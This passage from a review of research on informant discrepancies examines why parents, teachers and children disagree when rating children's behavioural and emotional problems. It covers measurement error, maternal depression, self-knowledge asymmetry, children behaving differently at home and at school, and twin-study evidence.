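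Chan and colleagues describe the reliability of the broad symptom scales and the children's agreement with their caregivers on them as promising at both ages. On the scales about social life, the four-year-olds' answers were less consistent from item to item. About half the mothers had experienced major depression during the child's lifetime, so the families were not typical, and the team had excluded children with developmental delays. In earlier work with the interview, the narrower scales varied widely in internal consistency, with Cronbach's alpha for different symptoms ranging from 0.36 to 0.81.

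Mothers and children already disagree in several ways by the time the children are six. Ringoot, van der Ende and colleagues compared puppet interviews with 5,414 six-year-olds to checklists completed by their mothers in *Why Mothers and Young Children Agree or Disagree in Their Reports*. They sorted the families into four profiles, which differed in the number of problems, who reported more of them, and by how much.

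Comparing a parent-child correlation from puppet interviews at age six with one from questionnaires at fourteen does not isolate the effect of age, because the method also changes. At six, the child talks to puppets while the mother answers a checklist. There is good evidence that children under 11 can say something useful about themselves, but there is no sound basis yet for deciding whether they agree with their parents more than adolescents do.

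### Average scores

Informants' average scores show a different pattern from their agreement on how children rank. Among the Dutch adolescents, self-ratings of anxiety and depression rose with age, especially for girls, while adults' ratings fell, especially for boys. Self-ratings of externalising problems also rose overall while adults' ratings fell. For attention problems, the three informants' averages were close together at age 11 and far apart at 18.

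*Agreement of informants on emotional and behavioral problems from childhood to adulthood* (Van der Ende, Verhulst and Tiemeier, 2012) used seven assessments of 1,875 people over 24 years, with partners as informants once the participants were adults. The correlations between informants' reports depended more on which two informants were compared than on age or the kind of problem. However, the differences between informants' scores for internalising problems typically grew as participants got older, and participants usually reported more problems in themselves than other informants did.

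That study covers ages 4 to 40, but no participant was followed for all 36 years. According to the *Discussion* chapter of the thesis that reprints both Dutch studies, the youngest participants were followed from age 4 to 28 and the oldest from 16 to 40, so the researchers had to combine overlapping age groups to cover the full range. The study is therefore weaker evidence about any one person's development than about differences between age groups, though it is still the best available over such a span.

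The gap between informants can also be smaller for older children. In Shanghai, Du and colleagues found average total difficulties scores of 10.9 from parents and 9.3 from teachers for children aged 3 to 10, but almost no gap for those aged 11 to 17, with averages of 9.8 and 9.6. Parents reported fewer problems in the older group, and teachers reported slightly more. The two age groups were made up of different children, and the questionnaire was different from the Dutch one.

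Changes in average scores matter in practice even when the correlation between informants is steady. Van der Ende and Verhulst note that clinicians who compare informants using the same norms for all adolescents will underestimate the usual gap for older ones and overestimate it for younger ones, since a difference between a mother's and son's reports that would be unusual at 11 may be ordinary at 17.

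### Trends produced by the scores

The correlation between two informants' reports can change with age even if their views of the child do not. One cause is a change in the reliability of either form, because random error limits the correlation.

Suppose that parent and child would correlate at 0.50 if both answered without random error, and that the parent's form has a reliability of 0.80. If the child's answers have a reliability of 0.50 at age six and 0.80 at age fourteen, the highest possible correlation is 0.63 at six and 0.80 at fourteen. The observed correlation is 0.50 times that maximum, or 0.32 at six and 0.40 at fourteen. This rise comes only from the child answering more consistently, though it could be mistaken for parent and child understanding each other better. Agreement can also seem to fall if older children find a form tedious and tick boxes carelessly.

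The other cause is how widely children differ. Imagine that each informant's score is the sum of a part that both informants pick up and a part peculiar to that informant, and that the peculiar parts are unrelated and equally variable. The correlation is then

r = shared variance / (shared variance + peculiar variance)

If the shared variance is 1 and the peculiar variance is 4, the correlation between informants (r) is 0.20. If the children then differ more from one another, and the shared variance rises to 3 while the peculiar variance stays at 4, r rises to 0.43, even though neither informant has become a better judge.

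This may partly explain the increases in the Dutch sample. The clearest increase was on the scale for delinquent behaviour, which includes lying and truancy. The correlation between boys' and parents' reports rose from 0.18 to 0.45, and between boys' and teachers' reports from 0.11 to 0.39. If few twelve-year-olds play truant, most score near zero and there are few differences between them for informants to agree on. By seventeen some play truant often and others never, which even a poorly informed parent may notice. Van der Ende and Verhulst found that self-reported delinquent behaviour increased with age, which is consistent with this explanation, but a higher average does not prove that scores were more spread out.

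In Shanghai, the spread of scores hardly differed between the age groups. The standard deviation of total difficulties was 4.8 and 5.0 on the parents' form and 5.6 and 5.8 on the teachers' form. Any age difference in agreement there would therefore need an explanation other than spread.

In the UK records, parents and children agreed less about conduct problems when the clinician had recorded conduct problems alone (a correlation of 0.50) than when the clinician had recorded emotional problems alone (0.62). The standard deviations in the two groups were almost the same, so the gap cannot be explained by the first group all having high scores that differed little from each other. Cleridou and colleagues suggest that young people with conduct problems underrate them. Their average self-rating was lower than their parents' rating (4.8 against 5.4 out of 10), but underrating lowers a correlation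 only if some young people do it much more than others.

The young people with conduct problems alone were on average nine months younger than those with emotional problems alone. The records probably contain fewer of the families that agree least about conduct as age rises, which could hide a slight decline in agreement.

### Possible causes of a real change

In the Dutch results, parents and adolescents agreed more about delinquent behaviour at the older ages. This goes against the idea that parents lose track of adolescents simply because they spend less time with them, since agreement should then weaken most for what happens away from home. Reduced contact is a better explanation for the growing gap in reported anxiety and depression. Adults can't see that someone feels unloved or worthless, so they have to learn it from conversation. Adolescents also scored themselves higher than adults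 did on the scales for withdrawal, which includes refusing to talk, and bodily complaints, such as headaches, but those gaps did not grow with age.

Concealment could widen the gap in averages without reducing the correlation. Suppose every adolescent hides half of their rule-breaking. The parents' scores will be too low, but the adolescent who breaks the most rules will still have the highest score. The order changes only when some adolescents hide nearly everything and others almost nothing. Van der Ende and Verhulst think adolescents probably conceal delinquent behaviour to avoid the consequences. They doubt that adults know about it but are too embarrassed to report it, because teachers have less cause for embarrassment than parents yet reported fewer problems.

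If children come to know themselves better as they grow older, their reports should agree more with those of other informants, while agreement between parents and teachers should stay the same. Blatný and colleagues cite personality research in which adolescents and young adults overestimate their good qualities, and self-ratings come closer to observers' ratings in later adulthood. Their own study found no such change over four rounds, but 18 months may be too short to show one. Among the Dutch adolescents, agreement with parents rose slightly with age, but agreement with teachers did not rise consistently, so support for the self-knowledge explanation is weak.

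The meaning of an item may also change with the child's age. The parent version of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire covers ages 4 to 17. A parent who reports that a four-year-old often lies may be thinking of the child denying having taken a biscuit, while the parent of a sixteen-year-old may be thinking of lies about where the child spent the night. "Restless" can describe a young child who runs around the room or an adolescent who sits still but feels unable to settle. A parent and an adolescent could then disagree more because they understand the question differently, even if they have noticed the same things.

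Czech pupils' standards shifted during the study, as they came to rate all seven social skills as less important. Their teachers' ratings did not change in the same way. A change in agreement with age may partly reflect a change in what the form measures. Researchers can check for this by testing whether items relate to the underlying characteristic in the same way at different ages, a property called measurement invariance, although De Los Reyes and colleagues object to using such tests to interpret disagreement between informants.

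A constant correlation can also hide a change in who knows more. *Discussion* describes a 2007 review that ranked informants by how much their reports added to other information or helped in clinical work. For younger children, the review ranked parents first for both internalising and externalising problems. For older children, it ranked the children themselves first for internalising problems and teachers first for externalising ones. Mothers' and daughters' reports might correlate at 0.3 when the girls are six because the girls cannot yet describe their worries well, and again at 0.3 when they are sixteen because they no longer tell their mothers about them.

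## Error, bias and limited knowledge in the person reporting

A mother may no longer know what worries her child, may fill in the questionnaire carelessly, or may feel so low that small problems look large to her. If such faults caused most of the disagreement between informants, correcting for them should bring the ratings much closer together.

### Random error

Random error is the easiest fault to correct for. The attenuation formula links the correlation that researchers observe to the "true" one, which they would obtain from forms free of random error:

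observed r = true r × √(reliability of one form × reliability of the other)

When both forms have a reliability of 0.80, the square root of the product of their reliabilities is also 0.80, so an observed correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35. This raises agreement only slightly, as the two informants would put a random pair of children in the same order 61% of the time instead of 59%.

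Reliability figures can overstate how reliable a form is, though. De Los Reyes distinguishes random error from transient error, such as the effect of an informant's mood on the day. A father who fills in the form after a terrible morning may score every item slightly too high. His answers are still consistent with each other, so Cronbach's alpha stays high, and the error shows up only if he repeats the form on another day. Even on the pessimistic assumption that allowing for transient error lowers both reliabilities to 0.60, the corrected correlation between parents' and teachers' reports would be 0.47, which is still far from agreement.

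Random error matters more to a psychologist who wants to interpret the gap between two scores. If the two forms are equally reliable and their scores equally spread out, the reliability of the gap is

(reliability − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the informants. With forms of reliability 0.80, this gives 0.72 for a parent and a teacher who correlate at 0.28, but only 0.50 for two parents who correlate at 0.60. Half the variation in the gaps between mothers and fathers would then be noise, so a clinician should be slower to read meaning into a gap between two parents than into one between a parent and a teacher.

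### Depressed parents

Bias pushes an informant's answers in a consistent direction. The best-studied example is the depression-distortion hypothesis, which holds that depressed parents over-report their children's problems because low mood makes them more likely to notice and remember bad moments than good ones. Nearly all the research on this hypothesis is on mothers.

Depressed mothers report more problems in their children than other mothers do. Richters and Pellegrini (1989), in *Depressed mothers' judgments about their children*, pointed out that these reports may be accurate. A mother's depression can affect her child, the two may share genes or hardships, and a difficult child can contribute to a mother's depression. Richters and Pellegrini compared mothers' ratings with teachers' and found no inflation linked to depression. Mowbray, Lewandowski and colleagues (2005), in *Relationship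 Between Maternal Clinical Factors and Mother-Reported Child Problems*, suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect it.

Richters (1992), in *Depressed mothers as informants about their children*, drew up standards for claims of distortion and applied them to 22 studies. None of the studies that claimed to find distortion met them. At a minimum, a fair test needs an independent measure of the behaviour that the mother is rating, and it must show that depressed mothers' ratings differ more from that measure than other mothers' ratings do. A teacher's rating is a weak choice for this measure because the teacher has not seen the child at home.

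Observers who watch the child directly are a better check on parents' reports. GoodTherapy's *How Accurate Are Parental Reports Regarding Children’s Emotional States?* describes a study by the psychologist Durbin in which 190 children aged three to six did ten tasks designed to bring out emotions such as fear and happiness. Mothers with a history of depression or anxiety rated their children as less happy and more fearful than other mothers did, and mothers' ratings differed significantly from the observers'. This is some of the better evidence for distortion, although a history of depression doesn't mean that a mother was in a low mood when she rated her child.

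Mowbray and colleagues studied 78 mothers with serious mental illness who had adolescent children. Mothers with more severe current symptoms reported more problems in their children, even after the researchers adjusted for the teacher's report, the child's age, sex and race, and the mother's diagnosis. The diagnosis made no difference. This would fit a bias that varies with the mother's current symptoms. But the teachers rated only seven kinds of classroom misbehaviour, months later, so the children of the most unwell mothers could have been more anxious or aggressive at home without the teachers' ratings reflecting it.

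Other results conflict. Mowbray and colleagues cite one study that linked mothers' depression to errors in reporting conduct problems and hyperactivity in boys but not girls, and another that found inflated reports of similar problems in girls but not boys. *The effects of maternal depression on their perception* is a Finnish study of 222 internationally adopted children aged 9 to 12, so shared genes could not explain its results. The gap between the mothers' and children's reports still varied with the mothers' depressive symptoms. On average, however, these mothers reported fewer problems than the children did. A mother who reported more than the other mothers might therefore have been closer to her child's own account.

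Some newer studies look for bias in the answers to individual items, instead of comparing informants. If two parents have equally aggressive children but one has a skewed view, that parent should score certain items higher. *Assessing Whether Negative Parenting Cognitions Bias Parent Report of Preschoolers’ Externalizing Symptoms* (Behrens, Edler and Valentino, 2024) tested this in about 1,120 American families with a child of around four. The study measured negative beliefs about children and parenting, such as approval of physical punishment, instead of depression. Among parents of equally aggressive children, those with fewer negative beliefs were more likely to report disobedience at home but less likely to report teasing, jealousy and loudness. These effects largely cancelled out, and aggression scores corrected for them correlated at 0.99 with the uncorrected scores. *Does maternal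 psychopathology bias reports of offspring symptoms?* (2021) applied the same kind of analysis to 8,507 mothers of children aged 9 to 11, and found only very small biases linked to the mothers' own symptoms.

However, this method estimates how aggressive a child is from the same parent's answers, so it can't distinguish a mother who exaggerates every item equally from a mother with a more aggressive child. Behrens and colleagues found that parents with more negative beliefs reported more problems overall. They attribute this to real differences between the children, but general exaggeration would produce the same result. These large studies are stronger evidence against bias on particular questions than against a general tendency to see the child too negatively.

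The child's mood is also linked to disagreement between reports. In *Whose Depression Relates to Discrepancies?*, De Los Reyes, Goodman and colleagues had 335 American mothers and children rate how much the child told the parents, how much the parents knew about the child's life, and how much the parents asked. Compared with other pairs, children with more depressive symptoms gave lower ratings than their mothers on all three scales, and mothers with more depressive symptoms gave lower ratings than their children on two. The child's symptoms by themselves accounted for about 4 to 8% of the variation in the disagreement, and the mother's for 3% at most. A study that measures only the mother's mood will miss the child's contribution and may wrongly treat the child's report as accurate.

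In his review of the wider literature, De Los Reyes concludes that the link between an informant's mood and disagreement often shrinks or disappears once researchers control for factors such as family functioning and the severity of the child's problems. Where the link remains, mood explains very little of the disagreement. Depression probably biases some mothers' reports, but too weakly to be a main cause of disagreement between informants.

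### Halo effects and standards of comparison

A halo effect occurs when an informant's overall impression of a child influences their ratings of separate characteristics. A teacher who finds a boy disruptive may also mark him as inattentive and unhappy without having noticed much of either. If his mother finds him charming, the two will disagree on nearly every scale just because their general opinions of him differ.

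Izquierdo-Sotorrío, Holgado-Tello and Carrasco (2016), in *Incremental Validity and Informant Effect from a Multi-Method Perspective*, found signs of a similar effect in 227 Spanish families. Children's ratings of their own internalising and externalising problems correlated at 0.54. Child and parent ratings of the same kind of problem correlated at only 0.13 to 0.34. A child's self-rated anxiety and low mood therefore predicted the same child's self-rated aggression better than it predicted a parent's rating of the child's anxiety and low mood. Some of the 0.54 surely reflects a real link between the two kinds of problem, because unhappy children are often irritable as well. The rest could come from a general self-image, or from a habit of ticking high or low numbers.

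Informants also judge a child against different groups. A lively boy's parents, for example, may have only his placid older sister to compare him with. Teachers can compare him with more children, but their ratings can also mislead. Blatný and colleagues cite a study in which teachers' ratings of boys' social competence fell between kindergarten and grade 6 while their ratings of girls stayed level. The teachers may have been comparing the boys with the girls, so the lower ratings may not reflect a real decline in the boys' competence.

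A teacher's strictness does not affect how pupils rank within one class, but most studies combine pupils from many classes, so a mild child with a strict teacher can be rated as having more problems than a difficult child with a lenient one. If differences in strictness accounted for a fifth of the variation in teachers' scores, removing them would raise a correlation from 0.28 to 0.31.

### The self-other knowledge asymmetry model

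An informant can be careful and fair and still not know the answer. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed a model that predicts whether people or those around them are the better judges of a given trait. The prediction depends on how easily others can see the trait (observability) and how strongly people count it as good or bad (evaluativeness). People have access to their own thoughts and feelings, so they should judge traits with low observability, such as neuroticism, better than others do. Others should be the better judges of highly evaluative traits, such as cleverness, because most people care about being clever and this distorts their view of themselves. Language models also describe themselves flatteringly, though not necessarily for this reason.

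To test the model, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. She then measured how the participants behaved. In the anxiety test, which she describes in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), each participant gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their body. Coders watched the recordings for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. Other tasks measured talkativeness, assertiveness, creativity and intelligence.

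Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but their friends were more accurate about their intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy on talkativeness and assertiveness, which anyone can see, although in the same essay Vazire expected close acquaintances to judge visible behaviour more accurately.

Vazire explains in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that the friends were more accurate even though they often rated participants higher than the participants rated themselves. They gave the highest ratings to the people who really were the most intelligent, so their rank-order accuracy was good although their mean-level accuracy was poor. Self-ratings were too high for some people and too low for others, and had almost no relation to the test results.

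Later and related studies support parts of the model:

- Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, tested it on 87 people who wore a sound recorder for two days, and found modest effects.
- Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, had earlier used four days of recordings and found self-ratings and others' ratings about equally accurate overall. People knew better than others how much they argued, and others knew better how often they attended class. Observability doesn't easily explain that result, since an argument always has a witness.
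- W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted behaviour better than people themselves did in nearly every comparison, even for an inward matter such as feeling cheated by life.

The results for abilities are also mixed. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) gave performance tests to 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds. Unlike in Vazire's study, both the young people and their peers could judge creativity. A later summary of this work, *Believing in one's abilities*, concludes that people mostly know more than others do about their own ability to deal with people. This does not fit the model well, because social skill is highly desirable. It also does not fit well with *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports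 of Social Skills and Performance Measures*, in which Heck, Brown and Chabris found that people with higher opinions of their social skills did worse on tests of social intelligence. The prediction about observability seems safer than the one about evaluativeness, which depends a lot on the ability and the test.

### A shy girl and an overconfident boy

A twelve-year-old girl might rate herself as very shy while her teacher rates her as sociable. Vazire discusses a similar case and suggests that both may be right. Shyness can mean feeling nervous around people, which is what the girl has in mind, or keeping quiet around them, which the teacher judges by how often she puts up her hand. According to Vazire's model, a psychologist should believe the girl about how anxious she feels, but could ask either of them how much she talks. This would explain why Czech pupils and teachers agreed moderately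 about extraversion and hardly at all about neuroticism.

Her mother may know about the nerves as well, if the girl tells her. Blatný and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people needed to be close to someone, not just see them often, to judge their less visible traits well. That fits the much higher agreement on neuroticism between American girls and their parents. Jørgensen, Vestergaard and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies*, studied 91 Danish girls with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships. Girls who described more trouble in their bonds with parents and friends also tended to rate their disorder as more severe than their parents did, perhaps because their parents heard less about it. But the girls reported on both their relationships and their symptoms,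 so a bleak outlook could have affected both reports, as it could for a depressed mother.

If a fourteen-year-old boy considers himself the cleverest in his class, the model predicts that his classmates will judge his intelligence more accurately than he does. Among the fourteen-year-olds whom Neubauer and colleagues tested, only peers gave valid estimates of verbal intelligence. Both the young people and their peers could judge numerical ability, perhaps because marks in mathematics are hard to dispute, so the boy's opinion of his mathematics deserves more weight. If self-ratings of intelligence are as scattered in adolescents as Vazire found, a psychologist can't correct his self-rating by subtracting a standard amount for vanity.

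It is less clear that his parents would judge him well. The model predicts that others judge evaluative traits better because they have less at stake, but parents have a lot at stake in their son's cleverness. They also have a lot at stake in questions about lying or cruelty, where they may feel that the answer reflects on the family. Vazire's tests compared people with their friends, so the model needs separate testing before anyone uses it to choose between a child's report and a parent's.

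### What these explanations leave over

A rough calculation shows how much disagreement the measurable faults could explain together. It assumes that random error makes up 20% of the variation in both parents' and teachers' scores, that differences in strictness make up another 20% of the teachers', and that parents' moods make up 5% of the parents'. That leaves 75% of the parents' variation and 60% of the teachers' to reflect the child as each informant knows them. If the faults are unrelated to each other and to the child's behaviour, correcting for them raises the correlation from 0.28 to 0.28 / √(0.75 × 0.60), or 0.42. The remaining disagreement must come from what each informant knows, or from children who behave differently at home and at school.

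Individual quirks also don't explain why a child's mother and father tend to disagree with the teacher in the same direction. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* compared ratings by mothers, fathers and teachers, and found that the mothers' and fathers' differences from the teacher's view of a child correlated at 0.71 to 0.82. One parent's depression can't easily produce a difference that both parents share, although couples do influence each other's opinions.

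For the same reason, a correlation between a mother's mood and her disagreement with a teacher does not by itself show that her mood distorts her reports. Suppose every mother reports her child's behaviour at home perfectly, every teacher reports behaviour at school perfectly, and the two kinds of behaviour correlate at 0.28. The mother's depression correlates at 0.30 with problems at home, where she and the child affect each other, and at 0.10 with problems at school. Her depression will then correlate at 0.17 with the gap between her rating and the teacher's, even though both ratings are accurate.

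Controlling for the teacher's rating, as Mowbray and colleagues did, hardly helps. In this example it lowers the correlation between the mother's depression and her own ratings only from 0.30 to 0.28, because the teacher's rating contains little information about the child's behaviour at home. To find out whether the mother exaggerates, researchers would need a separate record of that behaviour.

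## Children who behave differently at home and at school

A boy may throw things at home and sit quietly in class. If his mother reports aggression and his teacher reports none, both are right, and a psychologist who changed either report to match the other would make it less accurate. The 1987 meta-analysis called this difference between settings situational specificity and offered it as one reason why informants disagree.

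If informants see a child in different settings, and the child behaves differently in those settings, then even perfect informants would disagree. But real informants make mistakes, and a parent and a teacher who both rated at random would disagree too. So we can conclude that informants' disagreement partly reflects real differences in the child's behaviour only if each informant's ratings depend on what the child does in the setting that informant sees.

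The correlation between informants can't show how much children's behaviour really differs. If the errors of parent and teacher are unrelated, then

r = parent's accuracy × correlation between home and school behaviour × teacher's accuracy

where accuracy means the correlation between an informant's ratings and children's behaviour in the setting which that informant sees. Suppose r is 0.28. If both informants were perfectly accurate, behaviour at home and at school would correlate at only 0.28. If each had an accuracy of 0.70, the two kinds of behaviour would correlate at 0.57. If children behaved identically in both places, an accuracy of 0.53 for each informant would also give 0.28. Only an independent record of the child's behaviour can decide between these possibilities.

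Parents and teachers see children in different settings, and there is good reason to expect children to behave differently in each. In their 2022 paper on measurement invariance, De Los Reyes and colleagues point out that whatever provokes a problem may exist in only one setting. A child may be teased at school but not at home, or a parent may discipline the child differently from a teacher. Rescorla and colleagues cite a study of boys with conduct problems, some of whom were aggressive in all their interactions and others only when other children provoked them. A mother whose son is an only child might rarely see other children provoke him.

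### Preschoolers with a parent and with an examiner

In *Linking Informant Discrepancies to Observed Variations in Young Children's Disruptive Behavior* (2009), De Los Reyes, Henry and colleagues tested whether disagreements between mothers and teachers match differences in children's behaviour that outsiders can see. They recruited 327 children aged three to five from low-income families through two universities in the American Midwest. About 39% came from a clinic for disruptive preschoolers. Another 31% had worried a parent or other adult but had not used mental health services, and the rest had caused no concern. Every child attended preschool or day care, so a teacher could rate them.

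Each child took part in a 50-minute session with three parts. The child was with the parent in the first part, and in the second an examiner replaced the parent and joined in with the child. In the third, the same examiner stayed in the room but was busy with other work. Each part included similar tasks that tempted the child to misbehave, such as a frustrating task and one that required obedience.

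Coders who knew nothing of the children's histories scored 21 kinds of behaviour from 0 (normal) to 3 (atypical). Some concerned anger that was intense or hard to calm, and others defiance and inflexibility. For each of these two areas, in each of the session's three parts, the researchers counted the behaviours scored 2 or 3 and marked roughly the top quarter of children as high. This gave each child six yes-or-no results. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group children with similar patterns of results.

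Four groups fitted the data best. The first group, of 153 children, showed little disruptive behaviour throughout. Another 96 children were disruptive mainly with the parent, 49 mainly with the examiner, and 29 with both. So 145 of the 174 children in the three disruptive groups were disruptive mainly with one adult. It made little difference whether the examiner was joining in or busy.

Mothers had described their child's symptoms in an interview before the session, and teachers filled in a checklist by post. The researchers counted a child as disruptive according to an informant who reported at least three symptoms. Complete data were available for 288 children. At least one informant reported 124 of them as disruptive, but both did so for only 24. This table compares the reports with the behaviour in the laboratory:

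| Behaviour in the laboratory | Reported by neither | By mother only | By teacher only | By both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little disruption | 91 | 24 | 13 | 6 | 134 |
| Disruptive with parent | 45 | 26 | 9 | 6 | 86 |
| Disruptive with examiner | 24 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Disruptive with both | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 23 |

Only the mother reported 30% of the children who were disruptive with the parent, compared with 18% of those who showed little disruption. Only the teacher reported 20% of the children who were disruptive with the examiner, compared with 10% of those who showed little disruption. The odds that only the mother reported a child, rather than nobody, were 2.2 times as high for children who were disruptive with the parent as for those who showed little disruption. For teachers and the examiner, the odds ratio was 2.6. When the adult in the laboratory did not match the informant,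 the odds ratios were 1.4 and 1.1, and neither was statistically significant.

Those comparisons don't directly test whether the matching informant was more likely than the other to report the child. A direct test is possible with the 51 children who were disruptive with one adult and reported by only one informant. The matching informant made the report for 35 of them, compared with about 28 expected by chance. The odds ratio is 3.7, but with so few children the plausible range is about 1.1 to 13, so this only weakly supports situational specificity.

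Agreement between informants was more clearly related to what the coders saw. The odds that both informants reported a child, rather than neither, were 27 times as high for children who were disruptive with both adults as for those who showed little disruption, and the lower end of the plausible range was 6 times.

De Los Reyes and colleagues also considered whether severity could explain the pattern, since milder cases are easier to miss. They found no significant link between which informants considered a child impaired and how the child behaved in the laboratory, but this test included only 106 children. They also coded how harshly or inconsistently mothers handled their children, and allowing for this moved only two children to a different group. Even if a mother's harshness made her child misbehave with her, her report of the misbehaviour would still be correct.

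The session had other weaknesses as a model of home and school. The parent's part always came first, so differences in the child's behaviour with the parent and the examiner could partly reflect the child getting used to the room or growing tired. There were no classmates present, and the examiner was almost a stranger, whereas the teachers had known the children for nine or ten months on average.

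Most of the disruption was temporary. A year later, 73 of the 88 children who had been disruptive with the parent, and 29 of the 41 who had been disruptive with the examiner, showed little disruption with anyone. Of the 27 who were still disruptive, 21 were disruptive with the same adult as before, so misbehaving with one kind of adult may be a lasting disposition for a minority of children. For most of these preschoolers, a mother's report could have been accurate at the time without describing a lasting trait.

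### Evidence from twins

A child can also behave differently with two people in the same home. Twin studies test whether the part of a mother's rating that differs from the father's is merely error. They compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people.

If the mother's private view of her twins is more similar for identical than for fraternal pairs, something in the children that depends on their genes is probably affecting her ratings but not the father's. Error alone would not produce this difference. Random slips on one twin's form are unrelated to slips on the other's, so they would not make the twins' scores alike. A steady bias, such as a bleak outlook, would raise both twins' scores, but by the same amount in identical and fraternal pairs.

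Fedko, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2016), in *Heritability of Behavioral Problems in 7-Year Olds*, applied this reasoning to 12,310 pairs of Dutch twins. For aggressive behaviour, the correlations between the scores of the two twins were:

| Who rated the twins | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Mother rated both | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Mother rated one, father the other | 0.64 | 0.40 |
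| Difference | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The bottom row is the similarity that comes from the mother's private view, because it disappears when the father rates one of the twins. If genes contribute an amount A to this similarity in identical twins, they contribute half of A in fraternal twins. Anything else that makes her view of the two twins alike contributes the same amount, C, to both:

- identical twins: A + C = 0.23
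- fraternal twins: ½A + C = 0.18

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.05, so A is 0.10 and C is 0.13. The parents' ratings of the same child correlated at 0.72, so the mother's private view makes up 0.28 of the variation in her ratings. Taking away A and C leaves 0.05, which is particular to one twin and includes random error. These results are close to those of Fedko and colleagues' full model, in which 9% of the variation in mothers' ratings of aggression was genetic and unique to the mother, and 14% was the kind they attribute to bias.

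Across all the scales, the genetic part unique to one parent ranged from 0 to 22% of the variation. It was absent from mothers' ratings of anxiety and depression, for example, but made up 16% of the variation in fathers' ratings. Bartels, Boomsma and colleagues (2007), in *Twins and the study of rater (dis)agreement*, had earlier found that disagreement between raters accounted for 35% of the variation in internalising problems, and that up to 17% of this disagreement was genetic, or at most about 6% of all the variation. They also found that influences common to both twins but unique to one rater made ratings more stable over time. This could mean that bias persists for years, so a parent's ratings are not necessarily accurate just because they are consistent.

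*Assessing Genetic Influences on Behavior* (Kan, van Beijsterveldt and colleagues, 2014) analysed parents' and teachers' ratings of attention problems in about 4,200 pairs of Dutch twins aged 12. Genes seemed to account for about 75% of the variation when the same person rated both twins, and about 54% when a different person rated each twin. For teachers, the figure was 78% if the twins had the same teacher and 52% if they had different ones. Kan and colleagues attribute the gap to genetic effects on behaviour that each informant sees in a particular context. When a different person rates each twin, a standard twin analysis misclassifies these effects as environmental differences between the twins.

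However, their statistical model did not account for a bias that affects the ratings of both twins, which could also widen the gap. The data on seven-year-olds suggest that bias is not the main cause, at least for parents. For attention problems, the correlation between twins was 0.20 higher for identical twins and 0.12 higher for fraternal twins when the mother rated both than when each parent rated one. A bias would increase both correlations by the same amount, while a simple genetic effect would increase the correlation for fraternal twins by half as much as for identical twins. The observed increases are closer to the genetic pattern.

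A genetic influence on one parent's view of a child doesn't prove that the child behaves differently with that parent. Two parents could see the same behaviour at dinner, but one might consider fidgeting a problem while the other objects to talking back. If fidgeting and talking back are both partly genetic, the part of each parent's view that the other doesn't share will also show a genetic influence. A prejudice about a child's looks could have the same effect, because identical twins look alike.

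Parents may also exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins. According to *Parents and teachers ratings of problem behaviours in children*, researchers have found signs of such contrast effects in parents' ratings of ADHD and anxiety, but not of conduct problems. This exaggeration lowers the correlation between fraternal twins and makes genes look more important than they are. It probably affects the results for aggression less than those for attention.

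### Objections to situational specificity

Parents talk to each other about their child and may come to share an opinion that neither would have formed alone. They could therefore agree closely with each other, and differ from the teacher in similar ways, because of conversation and shared standards as well as a shared setting. Two secondary-school teachers of the same adolescent provide a rough check, because they probably discuss the adolescent less than two parents do. Such teachers agree less closely than two parents, but more closely than informants in different roles. Conversation may partly explain why parents agree more closely than teachers, but the teachers also see the adolescent in different lessons, which could lower their agreement.

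The preschool study provides a better answer, since its coders were strangers who took no part in conversations between mothers and teachers. Shared opinions can't easily explain why the mothers' reports matched what the coders saw when the child was with the mother. But the study can't show how much of the parents' closer agreement with each other comes from seeing the child in the same setting and how much comes from talking to each other.

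Few studies have observed the same children both at home and at school. In 2013, De Los Reyes acknowledged that psychologists had developed theories of informant discrepancies without convincing data that the discrepancies can be meaningfully interpreted. In the 2022 paper, De Los Reyes and colleagues call the case that they can be "open and shut", citing among other work a study that linked discrepancies to behaviour in tasks based on home and school. Their ten pieces of evidence are less conclusive than that. One is the theory itself, and three others show only that discrepancies are large and widespread, which would also be true if informants were often wrong.

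Some of their evidence comes from a study of adolescents in acute psychiatric care. Those whose parents reported many internalising problems that the adolescents did not report were especially likely to receive regular antipsychotic drugs or locked-door seclusion. The disagreement was clearly informative, but it did not necessarily show that the adolescents behaved differently in different settings. They may have hidden their distress, or the staff may have responded to the parents' alarm.

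Many discrepancies between informants also match no observed difference in the child's behaviour. In the preschool study, 24 of the 64 children whom only the mother reported as disruptive showed little disruption in the laboratory, as did 13 of the 36 whom only the teacher reported. Defenders of situational specificity can reply that 50 minutes is a small sample of a child's life, and some children surely do have tantrums only at bedtime or fight only with classmates. But if they count every match as support and attribute every mismatch to too little observation, no result could count against the theory.

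De Los Reyes and colleagues say that it would count against the theory if well-designed studies found no link between discrepancies and independent measures of the child. That is a lenient test, because a theory that explained a tenth of the disagreement could pass it. They accept that some discrepancies may reflect bias.

Parents' reports can differ from observers' records even when the parent is in the room. *In the Eye of the Beholder?* (Moens, Weeland and colleagues, 2018) compared the two for 386 Dutch children aged four to eight, using a system for coding parent-child interaction, and found only small associations. A difference between home and school can't explain this, although the parents' answers drew on far more of the child's life than the observers saw.

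A stricter test would be to record the same children repeatedly at home and in class, then check whether the gap between the mother's and the teacher's scores is widest for the children whose behaviour differs most between the two settings. The preschool study could not do this because the mothers' interview and the teachers' checklist were too different for the researchers to subtract one score from the other.

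## Observed behaviour and laboratory tasks compared with ratings

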